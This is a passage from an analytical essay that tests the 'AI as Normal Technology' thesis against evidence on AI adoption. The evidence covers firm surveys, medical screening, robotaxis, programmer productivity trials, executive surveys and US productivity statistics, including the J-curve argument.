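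This looks like the early stage of electrification, when factory owners replaced the engine but kept the building. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives some signs of what could follow. It reports that firms which use AI in more functions, and invest more in changing their operations around it, are more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. Wider use by workers is not linked to job cuts once those two factors are controlled for. As the essay would predict, AI affects employment at the firms that reorganise, although a correlation cannot show whether the reorganisation or the job cuts came first.

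Businesses' reasons for not adopting AI are harder to interpret. In North Carolina, businesses with no plans to use AI most often said it was "not applicable" to them. A roofing company that gives this answer may be right, or it may not know that AI could prepare its quotes. The state's businesses often mentioned a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. The essay's account of slow learning applies to companies that are unaware of AI's uses. If a company has no use for AI yet, it has nothing to learn, and adoption would depend on better products.

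### What firms expected

The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, so their expectations can be compared with what happened. If organisational obstacles repeatedly surprised firms, actual use should consistently fall short of expectations. Highfill and Samuels made this comparison for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as fast.

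TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error at under two percentage points. An error of that size would be large relative to AI use in the early period, when only about 4% of firms used it.

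A few firms have since adopted AI sooner than they expected. In Census Bureau surveys up to May 2026, no more than 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but by 1 November 25% were using it. Most firms without AI had no plans to use it in the near future, so the typical one was not repeatedly trying and failing to introduce it. These figures don't show whether firms foresee how long it will take to use AI well.

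### Doctors' notes and diagnoses

In the Census Bureau's survey, AI use in health care is slightly above the average for all firms. Kent Applied shows that 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. The sector has been above the average since the Bureau introduced the new question, though its lead has narrowed. Doctors' offices and other outpatient services use AI at about twice the rate of nursing and residential homes. But the survey does not distinguish a clinic that uses AI to write up appointments from one that uses it to read scans, and claim 4 is about the second kind of use.

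The American Medical Association's surveys of doctors separate diagnosis from paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them to show that although most doctors use AI, only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. They consider even this use reasonable, because an unreliable model can still help a doctor catch errors. Over the same period, according to the association's *Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025), the share of doctors using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 13% to 21%, and the share using it for any purpose rose from 38% to 66%. AI use grew much faster for paperwork than for diagnosis, as "AI as Normal Technology" predicts. However, the surveys predate most of the models that reason before they answer, so they are weak evidence about what doctors do in late 2026.

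Breast screening provides a stronger test because AI contributes directly to a serious decision. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared screening with AI to the normal practice of having two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

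The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Better models could not have shortened that wait, which makes it a clear example of a safety speed limit. As a result, the software was already several years old when the evidence appeared.

Some screening programmes began using AI routinely before the full results were out. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann and colleagues studied 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. They used it for more than half of about 463,000 women, and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without. Radiologists still made the final decision in both this study and the Swedish one. Britain has moved more cautiously.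 In February 2025 its government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women to decide whether the health service should adopt such tools.

Germany and Britain could buy similar software, but their health systems require different amounts of evidence before changing a national programme, so reliability alone does not explain these differences. Hospitals can also require too little evidence, as many did with Epic's sepsis tool.

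### Driverless cars

The lag between development and use has been longest for driverless cars, which have no driver to check their decisions as a doctor can check a medical AI's. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

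Waymo's driverless service is a real business, but it accounts for a tiny share of American driving. By September 2025, its cars had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total after 16 years of development was less than 0.005% of one year's driving.

Regulation is part of the reason robotaxis have spread slowly. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Arizona imposed few conditions on driverless cars, but Waymo still needed years of testing before it opened there. For most of the period the technology was not reliable enough, and developers could only find out how reliable it was by driving. Cost has become more important, because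 each new city needs cars, depots and detailed maps. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 to pay for its expansion.

Waymo has grown fast since its cars became reliable enough to deploy. It provided about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. The essay's account of driverless cars explains the first 15 years well, but it is less useful for explaining how quickly a technology can spread once regulators and passengers accept that it is safe.

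## Whether productivity has risen

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will help professionals modestly at first, and that large economic gains will come only after firms reorganise. If so, AI should clearly raise output in some tasks, raise it much less in whole firms, and hardly affect national productivity statistics yet.

### Single tasks

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant helped newer and less skilled agents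 most and made no significant difference to the most skilled.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) explains that the assistant may have passed on the best agents' methods to their colleagues. The paper describes a more recent field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and suggests that generative AI can disrupt how top agents work. A firm whose staff are already very good may therefore gain less than 14%.

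An early trial found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks for METR. The developers had worked on the same projects for five years on average, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Their misjudgment is a reason for caution about the evidence on workers and firms, most of which comes from asking people how much AI has helped them.

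Both studies tested tools that are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

The estimates are also probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*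 (2026), gives an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

A team does not necessarily get more done when AI speeds up its individual programmers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Some of the time one person saves therefore becomes work for somebody else. Growth rates alone don't show whether the teams lost more than they gained, since bugs may have been rare to begin with.

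### Whole firms

The gain also shrinks because each task is only part of what a firm does. Suppose a firm has 100 equally productive workers, and 20 of them spend half their hours answering customers. An assistant lets them answer 14% more customers per hour:

- 20% of workers × 50% of their hours × 14% = 1.4% more output for the firm

If checking the assistant's replies uses up half of that gain, 0.7% is left. Even this appears only if more customers are waiting or the firm gives its agents other work, because otherwise the time saved is idle time.

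*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, examines whether chatbots affected pay and hours in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to administrative records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. This is only indirect evidence about productivity, because the records would not show if a worker did more in the same hours for the same pay.

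Executives should be more likely to notice extra output, but in the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. An earlier version of the paper put the share at "over 80%". NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) gives the average productivity gain as 0.29%. The executives expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. In the United States, executives expect 2.3% and employees 0.9%.

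*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Atlanta Fed and elsewhere, reports more positive results from a survey of nearly 750 US financial executives. The survey asked them how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second, implied measure of the productivity gain. For example, a firm that credits AI with 2% more revenue and 1% more staff has an implied gain of about 1%.

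| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gains are higher because revenue takes time to rise and does not yet reflect better quality. METR's first trial suggests that executives may also be overestimating how much AI helps. The implied gain may itself overstate the gain for the whole economy, because a firm can raise its revenue by charging more or by taking customers from a rival, and neither makes the country more productive.

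The two surveys of executives disagree less than they seem to. In the Atlanta Fed data, at least three quarters of firms had no implied gain in 2025, so the positive average comes from a minority of firms. The smallest increase an executive could choose was "1 to 5%", and the next option down was "little to no change", so the firm in the example above, with its gain of 0.7%, would have counted as zero. An AI assistant can therefore make support agents 14% faster while most executives truthfully report no effect on their firm.

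These surveys ended in January 2026, and their figures for the rest of the year are forecasts. In July, the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reported that AI was helping firms in its region expand output with their existing staff, which would raise productivity.

### The national figures

US labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data as reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and, for 2025, in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

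| Period | Growth in output per hour, at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2025, compared with 2024 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

Productivity growth was strong in the latest quarter, and the figure may be revised upward. After the Bureau published that figure, the government raised its estimate of economic growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But quarterly productivity growth varies widely. The yearly rate is steadier, and it did not pick up during 2026, although many more firms were using AI.

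The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the economic data so far fit the essay. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, Thompson (2026) pointed out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. This evidence counts against a rapid upheaval, but the data would look much the same if AI were not very useful. Growth has also been well above average since he wrote.

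Brynjolfsson has made the strongest case that the gains are accelerating. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and argued that the country was beginning to see returns on its investment in AI. The official figure for 2025 is lower, at 2.1%, or 2.5% if measured from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Both official figures are well above the pre-pandemic rate.

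Productivity growth sped up too early for AI to have started the acceleration. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates it to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Even in September 2023, under 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI may have added to the faster growth later.

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), by the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, calculates that productivity grew by 2.16% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019. To look for AI's contribution, the economists compared the time that workers in each industry said AI saved them with how far the industry's productivity growth had risen above its earlier trend. Each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with 2.7 points of extra productivity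 growth, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

Bick and colleagues stress that this does not prove AI caused the growth. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time saved account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The effect is also suspiciously large. Saving 1% of working hours should raise output per hour by about 1%, so an increase of 2.7% suggests that industries that use AI heavily were also doing better for other reasons.

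Other causes are hard to rule out in the national data too. The pandemic changed where people work and which businesses survived. Building data centres adds to output whether or not anyone uses them productively, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Productivity is also hard to measure. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. Mostly as a result, its figure for annual productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. A revision of that size could easily hide an effect of AI as small as the one executives report.

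### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures would not settle the question either, because firms do the work of reorganising before they see the benefit. Statisticians count the hours that a firm spends redesigning its work and retraining its staff, but mostly do not count the new way of working as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper.

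Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 products a year. In the second year, it takes 10 workers off production to redesign the work. In the third year, everyone uses the new method.

| Year | Workers making products | Workers redesigning the work | Products made | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 |

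Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, although the ten workers are making something valuable. It then rises by 33%, even though the new method makes each worker only 20% more productive than at the start.

There are two reasons to doubt that the US economy is in the dip. First, productivity has been growing faster than its earlier trend, so any dip must be small or hidden by other causes. Second, most firms do not seem to be investing much in reorganisation. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports that more than half of firms' AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. The median small firm expected to spend only $12,500 on AI in 2026. These figures leave out the time staff spend learning the tools, but a firm that only subscribes to a chatbot has made little investment that could raise its productivity later.

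A small effect today could therefore mean that AI's benefits will stay small, or that AI is a powerful technology that firms have barely begun to reorganise around, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Baslandze and colleagues cite forecasts of both outcomes. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a similar method and estimate a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points every year.

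The best way to tell these futures apart would be to follow similar firms with the same AI tools, where only some of the firms reorganise. If AI is powerful but slow to pay off, the firms that reorganise should fall behind for a year or two and then pull clearly ahead. If the technology is weak, they will go through the disruption and gain little. The Census Bureau has asked firms whether they have changed their workflows for AI, so researchers could begin by linking those answers to the same firms' later revenue and payroll.
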